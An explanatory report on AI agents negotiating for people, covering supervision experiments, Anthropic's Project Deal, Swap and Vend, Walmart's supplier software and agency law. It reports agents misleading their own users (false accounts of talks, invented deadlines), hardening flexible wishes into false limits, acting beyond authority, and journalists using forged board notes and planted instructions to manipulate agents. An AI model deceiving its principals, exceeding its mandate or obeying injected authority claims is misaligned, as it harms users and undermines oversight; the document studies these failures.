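Secrecy is the hardest limit to enforce automatically. A filter can stop a message that contains "$100", but an agent that raises its offer by $10 every time the seller hesitates reveals much of the same information. Liu's benchmark doesn't count leaks through the pattern of offers or secrets the agent paraphrases, so the true rate of disclosure may be higher than reported.

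The user can avoid part of the problem by telling the agent less. Suppose the user gives the agent a limit of $80 and stores the $100 figure only in the software. The agent then can't reveal the $100, and it has less reason to settle for $90. If the seller won't go below $85, the agent reports this and the user decides. The user has to answer an extra question, and may lose the bicycle by not answering in time.

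Code can also protect a deal with several issues. If the hotel manager has scored each term, the software can reject any package worth less than 50 points and leave the agent free to choose among the rest. It would block the 35-point deal in which the agent gives away the delivery date for nothing. It wouldn't help the agent find the 70-point deal, and it would enforce the wrong limit if the manager's scores were wrong.

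## Experiments that vary how much the user instructs and supervises the agent

In most simulations of AI bargaining, the agent receives one written mandate and then works alone. A real user could also advise the agent before it starts, answer its questions during the negotiation and approve the final deal. Several recent experiments vary this involvement, some with simulated users and some with real people.

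### A user who advises, answers and approves

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Jane Pan, You Lyu and colleagues had eight language models play seven bargaining games, each in two versions. In one version, the agent read its user's preferences in its instructions and negotiated alone. In the other, a second language model played the user. The agent had to learn the preferences by talking to this user, could ask more questions during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent before a deal counted. The opposing agent ran on the same model as the user's agent and had no user in either version. The comparison took 11,200 runs.

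Payouts were 13.7 percent higher on average with a user. To find out which part of the user's involvement mattered, Pan and colleagues added two less active users. One gave advice at the start but afterwards answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". The other gave no advice and only passed on the facts that the agent would otherwise have read in its instructions. Both approved every deal.

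| What the user does | Change in payout | Agent misleads the user | Misconduct toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises, answers questions and decides on the deal | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Advises at the start, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passes on the facts, then leaves it to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Is absent | – | – | 2.6% |

The gain came from what the user told the agent, and about half of it came from the first conversation. The advice seems to have made the agents bargain harder. They opened with more extreme offers in some of the games, usually conceded in smaller steps, and made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. A user buying a bicycle could try for the same effect by writing "start at $60 and raise the offer by at most $3 at a time" into the mandate, which would take less time than a conversation, but Pan and colleagues didn't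 test written advice of this kind.

The gain also depended on the game. It was 36 percent in a simple sale and 26 percent when the two sides split $100, but 12 percent in the sale of a used road bike and 1 percent in the sale of a car. In the two games where the agents divided several kinds of items, such as food, water and firewood for a camping trip, the user made no reliable difference. Advice seems to have helped the agents win a larger share of the surplus, but not to find trades that benefited both sides. If both sides had good advisers, much of that advantage might cancel out.

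GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, and it was probably a better adviser than most people would be. It is more capable than some of the agents it advised. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, gained the most from the advice, at 19.0 percent. Terra gained 9.6 percent when a copy of itself gave the advice, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 percent, which could be due to chance. In two of the games, Pan and colleagues also had other models play the user, and payouts rose there too. But a person who has never haggled may have little useful advice to give and will tire of answering questions.

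### Flexible wishes presented as fixed limits

Agents with a user also bluffed more. Pan and colleagues measured *preference hardening*, in which an agent presents its user's flexible preference as an absolute limit or falsely claims to lack the authority to go further. In one negotiation, the user told the agent that a figure was a goal, that worse terms could still be acceptable, and that it shouldn't make up a tougher limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable." Preference hardening occurred in 2.92 percent of runs without a user and 17.35 percent of runs with one. These agents took a harder line than their users had asked for, as did the human representatives who assumed that their principals wanted toughness.

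Bluffing through preference hardening had a correlation of only 0.08 with the agent's payout, compared with 0.39 for a more ambitious opening offer. Schelling's theory suggests this is because any agent can call a price final, so the other side has little reason to believe it. But the agents chose when to bluff. If they did so mainly in negotiations that were already going badly, bluffing may have helped more than the correlation suggests. The experiment also didn't include a limit that the agent could prove, so it isn't evidence against a cap that a seller can verify.

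Pan and colleagues don't count preference hardening as misconduct, because it can be a legitimate bargaining tactic. But it can lose the user a deal, as a low cap can. Sellers who see agents retreat from supposed limits will also stop believing the real ones.

The user can state in the mandate which figures the agent may call final, but the agent that said "non-negotiable" disobeyed a similar instruction. A marketplace could do more by displaying each agent's real approval rule, because an agent could then no longer pretend that it has to ask its user about $75.

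### What approval catches

Agents misled their own users at least once in 14.3 percent of negotiations. Most often, they misreported the state of the talks or left out an important option. Less often, they claimed to have done something they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One agent told its user that it would finalize the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9 percent.

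Misconduct toward the counterparty rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. Most cases were false statements about the offers made so far, but some involved invented urgency or promises outside the scope of the game. Negotiations lasted longer when a user was involved, which gave the agent more chances to go wrong and explains about a third of the increase. Neither kind of misconduct was associated with higher payouts, which suggests that much of it may have been error.

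In a follow-up with four of the models, Pan and colleagues removed the approval step but kept the rest of the user's involvement. Agents misled their users in 4.3 percent of negotiations, compared with 13.4 percent with approval, and the gain in payout was almost the same (22.5 percent, compared with 24.0 percent). But users are not necessarily safer without approval. An agent that never has to report the final deal has fewer opportunities to misreport it, and an average payout can hide the occasional terrible deal that an approval step is meant to stop.

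Final approval did protect the user in a negotiation over books, hats and a ball. The agent told the user that the other side was offering both hats and the ball, but the offer included only the hats. The user agreed. The software then attached the actual terms to the request for final approval. The agent blamed the discrepancy on the system, and the user refused the deal.

It failed in the $100 negotiation. The user told the agent to offer $42 and accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent promised to do so, but accepted $43 without making the counteroffer and told the user that the other side had "held firm". The user approved the request because the terms attached to it were accurate, but the agent's account of how it had reached them was false, and this may have cost the user a dollar.

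To catch this second kind of error, an approval screen would have to list each side's offers as well as the final terms, and the list would help only users who read it. When Pan and colleagues let the simulated users see the whole exchange, the agents misled them about as often as before, in 13.9 percent of negotiations. A user who approves every request without looking spends time on approvals without benefiting from them. The passive users in the main experiment gained nothing, and their agents still misled them 8.6 percent of the time.

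### Advisor, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 people who traded colored chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each color was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided whether to accept. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, and players could ignore the AI on any turn.

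| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Recommends a move, which the player can change | Comments on a move the player has drafted | Makes the move, with no veto |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Share of proposals made with it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in the group's surplus, in percentage points of the maximum | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

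The other 21 percent of players preferred no AI. The changes in surplus are relative to groups that played the same game without AI in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Those groups captured 53.7 percent of the possible surplus, so access to the delegate raised the total by about 16 percent.

The evidence for that gain is weaker than its size suggests. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time if the researchers had tested only the delegate, but they made three comparisons, which raises the figure to about 10 percent. The delegate groups' 62 percent was also higher than the 59.5 percent that AI agents achieved in simulations where they made all the decisions. Players in the delegate games still wrote about half of the proposals themselves, so luck may have inflated the result.

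Players who never delegated a proposal also seemed to benefit. They earned 21.6 percent more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than those who did delegate. The delegates may have improved the offers available to everyone. But this result, too, could be due to chance. Players also chose whether to delegate, and Zhu, Thain and colleagues warn that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play without help.

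They attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter", meaning that players with an advisor or coach changed or ignored the AI's good suggestions. Players altered about 29 percent of the advisor's proposals, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only about 31 percent changed their own offer after hearing from the coach, and players kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96 percent of the time.

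But the filter explains only part of the gap. Accepted proposals made with the advisor's help created almost as much joint surplus as accepted proposals from the delegate (3.20 compared with 3.29). The difference was larger for trades that players proposed without help, which created 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Players' edits to the AI's suggestions can't directly explain this larger difference.

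The preference for the advisor was also more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The instructions deliberately omitted that the AI was better at the game than most people, so players had no particular reason to give up control. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the AI took about ten of them to respond, which left users of the advisor and the coach less time to think, whereas someone using an agent to negotiate over a bicycle could take an evening to consider its advice.

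Players do well in the chip game by finding good trades, and keeping control didn't help them do that. Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the user's involvement helped when the agents bargained over price but not when they divided several kinds of items. Both results are consistent with having the user advise on price and letting the agent search for trades, though neither experiment tested this arrangement.

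Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI's move takes effect unless the user vetoes it within a set period. They didn't test this either. The software would have to enforce the period so that an agent couldn't set its own two-minute limit.

### How the wording of a mandate affects the result

A user who never checks on the agent still influences the outcome by writing its instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write one prompt for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's agent in negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. Participants could test both prompts in simulations as often as they liked. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. Participants' bonuses rose with the surplus their agents won.

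Everyone therefore had the same goal and access to the same technology, yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale in person. A numerical representation of the text accounted for about 63 percent of the variation. The writers' personal characteristics accounted for about 17 percent, even though the agents had no information about them. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to do what you want *machine fluency*, and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

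Two users who set the same $100 cap can pay quite different prices for the same bicycle, because the rest of the mandate affects how their agents bargain below the cap. A developer could reduce this gap by having the agent interview its user and write the instructions itself, as Claude did for the volunteers in *Project Deal*, Anthropic's trial with real goods.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, organized by researchers at MIT, that gives some idea of which instructions work. The researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, an apartment lease and a job. A second model rated how warm each prompt was, meaning how much it emphasized friendliness and understanding the other side's needs.

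Warm agents reached more deals than dominant agents but won less per deal. Suppose a friendly bicycle agent gains $20 per deal and closes 90 percent of its negotiations, while a pushy one gains $25 but closes only 60 percent. The friendly agent averages $18 per negotiation and the pushy one $15. In the competition's lease and job negotiations, where the sides could trade across issues, warm agents earned more overall because they avoided more impasses. A user deciding how low to set a cap faces much the same choice between reaching more deals and gaining more from each.

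The competitors chose their own wording, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways too. But the result suggests that an agent told only to be tough may lose more from failed negotiations than it gains on price. Some agents also did well by planting instructions for the other side's model in their messages, which works only as long as that model follows them.

Loose instructions can also make it easier to cheat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to delegate tasks to a machine in which they could earn more by lying, such as reporting a die roll that determined their earnings. People who trained the machine on examples or gave it a general goal, such as favoring profit over accuracy, tried to cheat more often than those who had to tell it exactly what to report.

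The research covered 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to a summary by Disabled World. About 95 percent of people were honest when they did the task themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they gave the machine a goal. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, describes similar effects whether people chose to delegate or had to, so a preference for delegating among dishonest people can't fully explain the results. The machines were also often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

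"Get me the best price you can" is a general goal of this kind. A user who would never write "invent a rival offer of $55" may be happy not to ask how the agent got the price down to $65. Reporting a die roll is much simpler than bargaining, so the figures may not hold for negotiations. Still, an agent could ask at the start whether it may make false claims, which would force the user to either forbid lying or openly request it.

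### A neutral model that serves both sides

When each side has its own agent, the agents have trouble finding trades because each has reason to hide what its principal wants. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a model that works for both sides without bargaining for either. They call it an *information fiduciary*, a third party that hears each side's secrets and must not use them to harm whoever shared them.

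Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small-business owner wanted. In the control group, their deal was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the two people separately and proposed a revised deal. If either rejected it, the original deal stood.

The order matters because revealing a secret is less risky once the price is settled. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch next week should hide this while bargaining, or the seller may hold out for more. Afterwards, the seller can't use the deadline to raise the price, because the buyer can keep the first deal. Yang and Nyarko cite a similar effect in an auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, in which suppliers could tell a buyer which project location would suit the buyer best. Before the auction, 42 percent of suppliers did so, compared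 with 94 percent of winning suppliers afterwards.

Suppose the user and the bicycle's seller have agreed on $75. The user tells the model that any pickup day is fine, and the seller tells it that collection by Friday would be worth $10 to them. The model can propose a Friday pickup at $70, which leaves each $5 better off. Neither had to reveal anything to the other while they were still negotiating the price.

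Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. Participants who had the extra step rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They also considered the deal fairer. The model kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms the pairs had overlooked, such as the payment date and who would handle the transfer. Before the model's proposal, only 16 percent of these pairs had agreed on any terms besides the price.

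In 1985, Howard Raiffa proposed improving a deal after both sides have agreed to it, but earlier software had little success with this. In a 2016 study by Johannes Gettinger and colleagues, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could be improved went on to improve them. The software in that study required people to state their preferences as numbers in advance and reopen the negotiation themselves. GPT-4.1 instead asked people about their interests in ordinary conversation and wrote the new deal for them.

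Yang and Nyarko infer from the high acceptance rate that the new deals were usually better for at least one side and worse for neither. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they didn't assign a value to each term. They also told participants that bonuses would depend on the quality of the whole agreement, including terms other than price, so a longer contract may just have looked better. And since nobody interviewed the control group, part of the difference in satisfaction could come from the attention of being interviewed.

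The arrangement avoids some of the usual problems of authority. The model can't commit anyone to anything. Both people must approve the deal, but neither can use that step to reopen the price, as a negotiator can by returning from "upstairs" with new demands. But each side has to trust whoever runs the model. A marketplace that learns how much a user needed a bicycle could use that information the next time the user shops there. Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

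A neutral model could also work alongside partisan agents. The agents for the hotel and the bicycle supplier might first agree on a price within their caps, without discussing anything else. A neutral model could then ask each side about repairs and delivery, and propose the long guarantee in return for letting the supplier choose the delivery date. Yang and Nyarko's experiment does not show how well this would work, because the people in it negotiated the first deal themselves.

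## AI agents trading real goods and negotiating for companies

Most agents in the experiments so far bargained over imaginary goods. A few projects have let AI agents trade things that people owned or companies needed, under very different mandates. In one market, agents bought and sold for a week without asking their users anything. Walmart's negotiating software trades only concessions the company has chosen beforehand.

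### A market without approvals

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a classified-ads market among employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The answers shaped the agents' instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each volunteer a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

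The agents then took turns at random in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging platform, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Users couldn't intervene, and the agents couldn't consult them during a negotiation or ask for approval at the end. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

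The users had discussed prices in their interviews, and buyers had a budget, which limited the agents somewhat. But an agent could choose which of several hundred items to pursue, whom to approach and what to offer, whereas Liu's simulated agents each negotiated a single bill or sale.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. An approval request would have prevented this if he had read it, but a price cap couldn't have, because the price wasn't the problem.

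Whether approval is worthwhile depends mostly on the price of the purchase. The average deal was worth about $22. If a user values the attention each request takes at $2, approving every $22 purchase is worthwhile only if it stops at least one completely worthless purchase in eleven. For a $100 bicycle, one in fifty would be enough. A user could therefore let the agent buy small things freely and make it ask about anything over, say, $50.

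Another agent, arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a move to a new home to explain its slow reply. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The mistake did no harm here, but an agent that invents details about a bicycle's condition could leave its user with an angry buyer.

Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. But they were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade cheap goods with colleagues. Anthropic did little to make the market competitive and says the setup does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

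### What a weaker agent costs

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which it was until they completed a survey about all four.

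Opus, the stronger model, did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person. The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Someone who made five deals would have been roughly $13 worse off with Haiku.

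Participants got their models at random, so differences between them can't easily explain the result. But the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, since part of the gap would come from searching rather than haggling.

The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they compared what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

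An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. An owner who wants it gone may be happy with $38, and would have approved the sale if asked. So an approval step that stops the purchase of a second snowboard may not prevent a poor price, because the user sees the offer but not what a better agent would have obtained. A minimum price of $50 would have ruled out the $38 deal, but the bicycle might not have sold.

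The buyer's agent in the $65 sale said at the start that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they soon settled in between. Liu's scripted counterparty would have held out for the full $100. The disclosure seems to have done the buyer little harm, perhaps because the seller's agent was as obliging as the buyer's, but a dealer's agent might not be.

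### Telling the agent to be tough

Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also be due to chance.

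Anthropic doesn't think the agents were ignoring their instructions. For example, one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout a bicycle negotiation.

But these results are too uncertain to show that aggressive instructions make no difference. The margin of error implied by Anthropic's figures is nearly $4 either way, so these instructions could have saved buyers about $3 per item, more than they gained from the stronger model. Participants also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways.

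Imas and colleagues found large differences between the prompts people wrote for a car sale. Extreme toughness can backfire. In the prompt-writing competition organized by MIT researchers, opposing agents routinely walked away from an agent built on the idea that only winning matters, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Project Deal's agents could turn to hundreds of other items, which should also have limited what an aggressive agent could gain.

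### What the agents didn't know about their users

A user's satisfaction with a purchase depends more on whether they want the item than on whether it cost $10 or $14. Project Deal offered no precise way to measure how much users wanted what they got, so Anthropic followed it with a more controlled market, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to find them a better one. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents' rankings.

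The agents ranked 61 percent of book pairs in the same order as their users did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for letting an agent choose alone, although many of the errors may have involved books that the person liked about equally.

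The agents traded well with the information they had. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and better haggling can't fix that. If the hotel manager forgets to say that repairs matter more than delivery, a more skillful agent will still push for early delivery and be more likely to get it.

Suppose two agents agree to swap books, each thinking its user would like the trade, and each is right 61 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both users would be pleased with only 37 percent of the swaps. In the other 63 percent, at least one user would get a book they like less than the one they gave up. Requiring both users to approve each swap would prevent those trades, but the users would spend much of their time saying no.

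The agent would do better to learn more about what its user wants before it trades. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a benchmark in which agents recommend books to simulated users, suggests how much this could help. Agents succeeded in 97.5 percent of tasks when they had all the user's requirements from the start, but in only 75.6 percent when they had to ask for them. When users never stated some requirements, the rate fell to 28.3 percent.

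In those last tasks, an agent that worked out the missing requirements from the user's rejections did much better than agents simply told to propose books first. Explaining the rejections also helped. An approval step can therefore teach the agent what the user wants as well as stop a bad deal. For example, a user who turns down a racing bicycle because of its handlebars tells the agent what to look for next. The agents in Project Deal couldn't learn this way because nobody could turn anything down.

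Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is stronger evidence than Project Deal's, because Anthropic assigned the instructions instead of letting participants choose them. But the result depends on which models and instructions were compared. If the models differ greatly in ability and the instructions are nearly the same, the choice of model will seem to matter more.

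Neither project varied the agents' authority in a way that would show its effect. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" changes how it bargains, but telling it to "ask me before you spend more than $50" changes what it can agree to. Such a limit could matter a great deal even if instructions about bargaining style hardly matter.

### Supplier contracts within preset ranges

Companies that buy from thousands of suppliers know what terms they want but can't afford to have a person negotiate every contract. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI negotiators for more supplier deals than any human team could handle, and the resulting contracts are binding.

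Walmart's system comes from Pactum, a negotiating software company. In *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, Remko Van Hoek, Michael DeWitt and colleagues described its first trial, at Walmart Canada. Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers, and many of the smaller ones had standard terms that nobody had negotiated. The trial covered 89 suppliers of goods Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts.

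Walmart decided in advance which trades the software could make. For example, the software could offer a supplier longer notice before Walmart ended the contract, in return for a discount or more time to pay. The supplier's staff negotiated with the software and could take their time over each reply.

The software reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers; Walmart's target was 20 percent. The negotiations took 11 days on average and saved 1.5 percent of the spending involved. Walmart later extended the system to other countries and reported agreements with 68 percent of suppliers and savings of 3 percent. DeWitt was a Walmart executive, so Walmart was reporting on its own project, and neither it nor Pactum has much reason to publicize a disappointing result.

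Savings of 1.5 percent on a $100,000 contract come to $1,500, and a few days of a human buyer's work could cost that much. For many of these suppliers, the realistic alternative to the software was no negotiation at all, so the results don't show that the software bargains better than a person.

The agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the suppliers would have accepted, because a company can raise the rate by asking for less. For some of the 36 percent who didn't agree, there may have been no terms that suited both sides, and some suppliers who did agree might have given a larger discount if the software had held out for it.

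A preset range suits this kind of purchase because these suppliers already worked with Walmart, so a failed negotiation usually meant that the old terms continued. The company could also leave its most important suppliers to human buyers. Tight limits do more harm when a failed negotiation means losing the deal, as it does for someone who needs a bicycle by Monday.

The limits may also have helped Walmart win concessions. A salesperson who can't persuade the software to go outside its range, and has no human buyer to call, is in much the same position as Schelling's house seller. But a small supplier has other reasons to give Walmart a discount, above all the fear of losing a huge customer. Separating these effects would require a trial in which some suppliers knew they could appeal to a person and others knew they couldn't.

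### Shops whose customers wanted free things

Walmart's suppliers wanted better terms and had no reason to embarrass the software, but customers of an AI-run shop in Anthropic's office did try to embarrass the AI. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, ran the shop for about a month under the nickname Claudius. It was told to make a profit, and it chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

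Customers talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes and several free items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking the cost. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified for its 25 percent employee discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

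Claudius could also be too passive. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. A minimum price would have stopped the sales below cost, but no limit on the agent's authority would have made it accept this offer and make the $85 profit.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) brought newer models, better tools and more supervision. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It had no access to a payment system, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Anthropic also gave it a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions.

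With Seymour in place, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and an approval step adds little if the approver is as easy to persuade as the agent.

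In most weeks, the shop no longer lost money. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the required procedures and suspects that the profits may have come despite the manager. But Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and customers were growing tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The pricing controls also did not cover other kinds of deals. An engineer asked for a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Software that restricted the agent to a list of permitted transactions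 would have handled both cases more reliably than a manager it could ask.

Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try the shop in their newsroom. Nearly 70 journalists took part, and they twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved and gave away a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

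The forged notes worked because a message could appear to change the supervisor's authority. Once Claudius believed that nobody could overrule it, the journalists didn't need to argue that zero was a good price. The notes would not have affected a checkout system that rejected any price below cost, or a payment system with its own spending limit. Whoever runs the shop would also need a way to change those limits that is separate from the agent, because people can talk an agent into lowering a price floor it controls.

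### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the agent could decide alone | Checks on its decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | What to trade, with whom and at what price | The user's budget and stated prices | An unwanted purchase; worse prices with the weaker model |
| Project Swap | Which books to pursue and what to offer | The short conversation with the user | Too little information about the user |
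| Project Vend, first phase | Products, prices and discounts | Few on pricing | Giveaways and sales below cost |
| Project Vend, second phase | Most everyday decisions | Required procedures, an AI manager, a person for purchases | A lenient manager; promises outside its job |
| Walmart's supplier negotiations | Terms within the company's ranges | Ranges set in advance | Possibly accepting less than suppliers would have given |

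Wide discretion had mixed results in these cases. Project Deal's agents had it, and most of their users were happy, but Claudius also had it and gave away a PlayStation. Walmart's software had the least discretion and made steady savings.

The obvious difference is that Project Deal's agents faced other Claude agents trying to help their own users, while Claudius faced people trying to trick it. The models also differed, and Claudius had more chances to go wrong, because a shop has to refuse the same request repeatedly and a persistent customer needs to succeed only once. Even frontier models that almost never broke a simple price limit in simulations might not keep to one through weeks of pressure from a whole newsroom.

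The published results also include the deals that agents made, but not the deals, good or bad, that a limit prevented. If a tighter range had kept Walmart from reaching a worthwhile agreement, the supplier would be counted among those that didn't agree, along with suppliers that could never have offered acceptable terms. Looking only at completed deals can therefore make a cap seem too strict or too loose, depending on which kind of mistake people notice.

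Anthropic could use Project Swap's method to properly test the effect of requiring approval, since it can run the same market many times. It could give some agents full authority and require others to get approval, then use each participant's ranking to decide whether a simulated user would accept a swap. This would show how many bad swaps approval prevents and how many good ones it loses. The simulated users would need to answer after a realistic delay, because a person who doesn't see the request until the next morning may find that another agent has already taken the book.

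## What agency law and payment standards say about an AI agent's authority

A user whose agent ignores a price cap may be able to refuse the deal. Suppose the user values the bicycle at $100 and caps the agent at $80, but the agent agrees to pay $95 to a seller who never knew of the cap. American law is fairly clear about whether the user must honor the deal if the agent is a person, but much less clear if the agent is a program.

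### A human agent who agrees to too much

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the human agent had actual authority to agree to $95 only if the agent reasonably believed, from what the user had said or done, that the user wanted this. The agent could not reasonably believe so if the user had said "Not a cent over $80," but might if the user had said "Around $80, but don't lose it," and the user would then owe the $95.

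If Sam had no actual authority, the seller can still enforce the deal by showing apparent authority, which means that something the user said or did led the seller to reasonably believe Sam could agree to $95. A message from the user saying "Sam will settle the price with you" would probably be enough. The user would have to pay, and could then claim the loss from Sam, who had a duty to stay within the cap. Sam might reply that there was no loss, since the bicycle is worth $100 to the user.

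DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a similar case from 1917. Thomas Edison's company hired singers to perform beside its recordings to show how accurate the recordings were. The company's agent was authorized to promise the singers payment only out of each recital's revenue, but promised them unconditional fees, which were standard in the music business. The company had to honor the promise because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit. A bicycle seller who has never heard of the $80 cap is in much the same position.

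The seller's belief must be based on the user's own conduct. In a 2006 case that DeMott also discusses, a man bought scrap railcars for $115,757.36 with a check that bounced. The seller sued a company that had given the buyer an email address, but the court ruled that the address alone didn't suggest he could buy railcars for the company. Under *Apparent Agency*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, the agent's own acts are never enough. If Sam merely claimed to represent the user, the user would owe nothing. The seller could sue Sam, because people who claim to act for someone else implicitly guarantee that they have the authority to do so.

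Lowering a cap mid-negotiation is risky for the same reason. Suppose the user tells the seller that Sam can go up to $100, then privately tells Sam to stop at $80. Sam loses actual authority above $80 on hearing the new limit, but keeps apparent authority up to $100 until the seller has reason to doubt it. If Sam hides the user's existence and pretends to be buying for themselves, the user still can't rely on a secret limit that a seller wouldn't have expected, and the seller can also demand the money from Sam.

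The user can also lose the right to object by approving the deal afterwards, for example by keeping the bicycle after learning the price. Lawyers call this ratification too, although here the approval comes after an unauthorized act.

### When the agent is a program

Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent under the Restatement. DeMott, who led its drafting, compares a program that makes deals to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way its user could not have foreseen, the consequences are the same as for any other tool.

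On this view, the $95 offer counts as if the user had typed it. The seller doesn't need to prove apparent authority, so the user can be worse off with a program than with Sam.

| Situation | Human agent | Program treated as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the seller that the agent would settle the price | User owes $95 | User probably owes $95 |
| Only the agent claimed to act for the user | User owes nothing | User probably owes $95 if they set the program to work |
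| The seller knew of the $80 cap | User owes nothing | User probably owes nothing |
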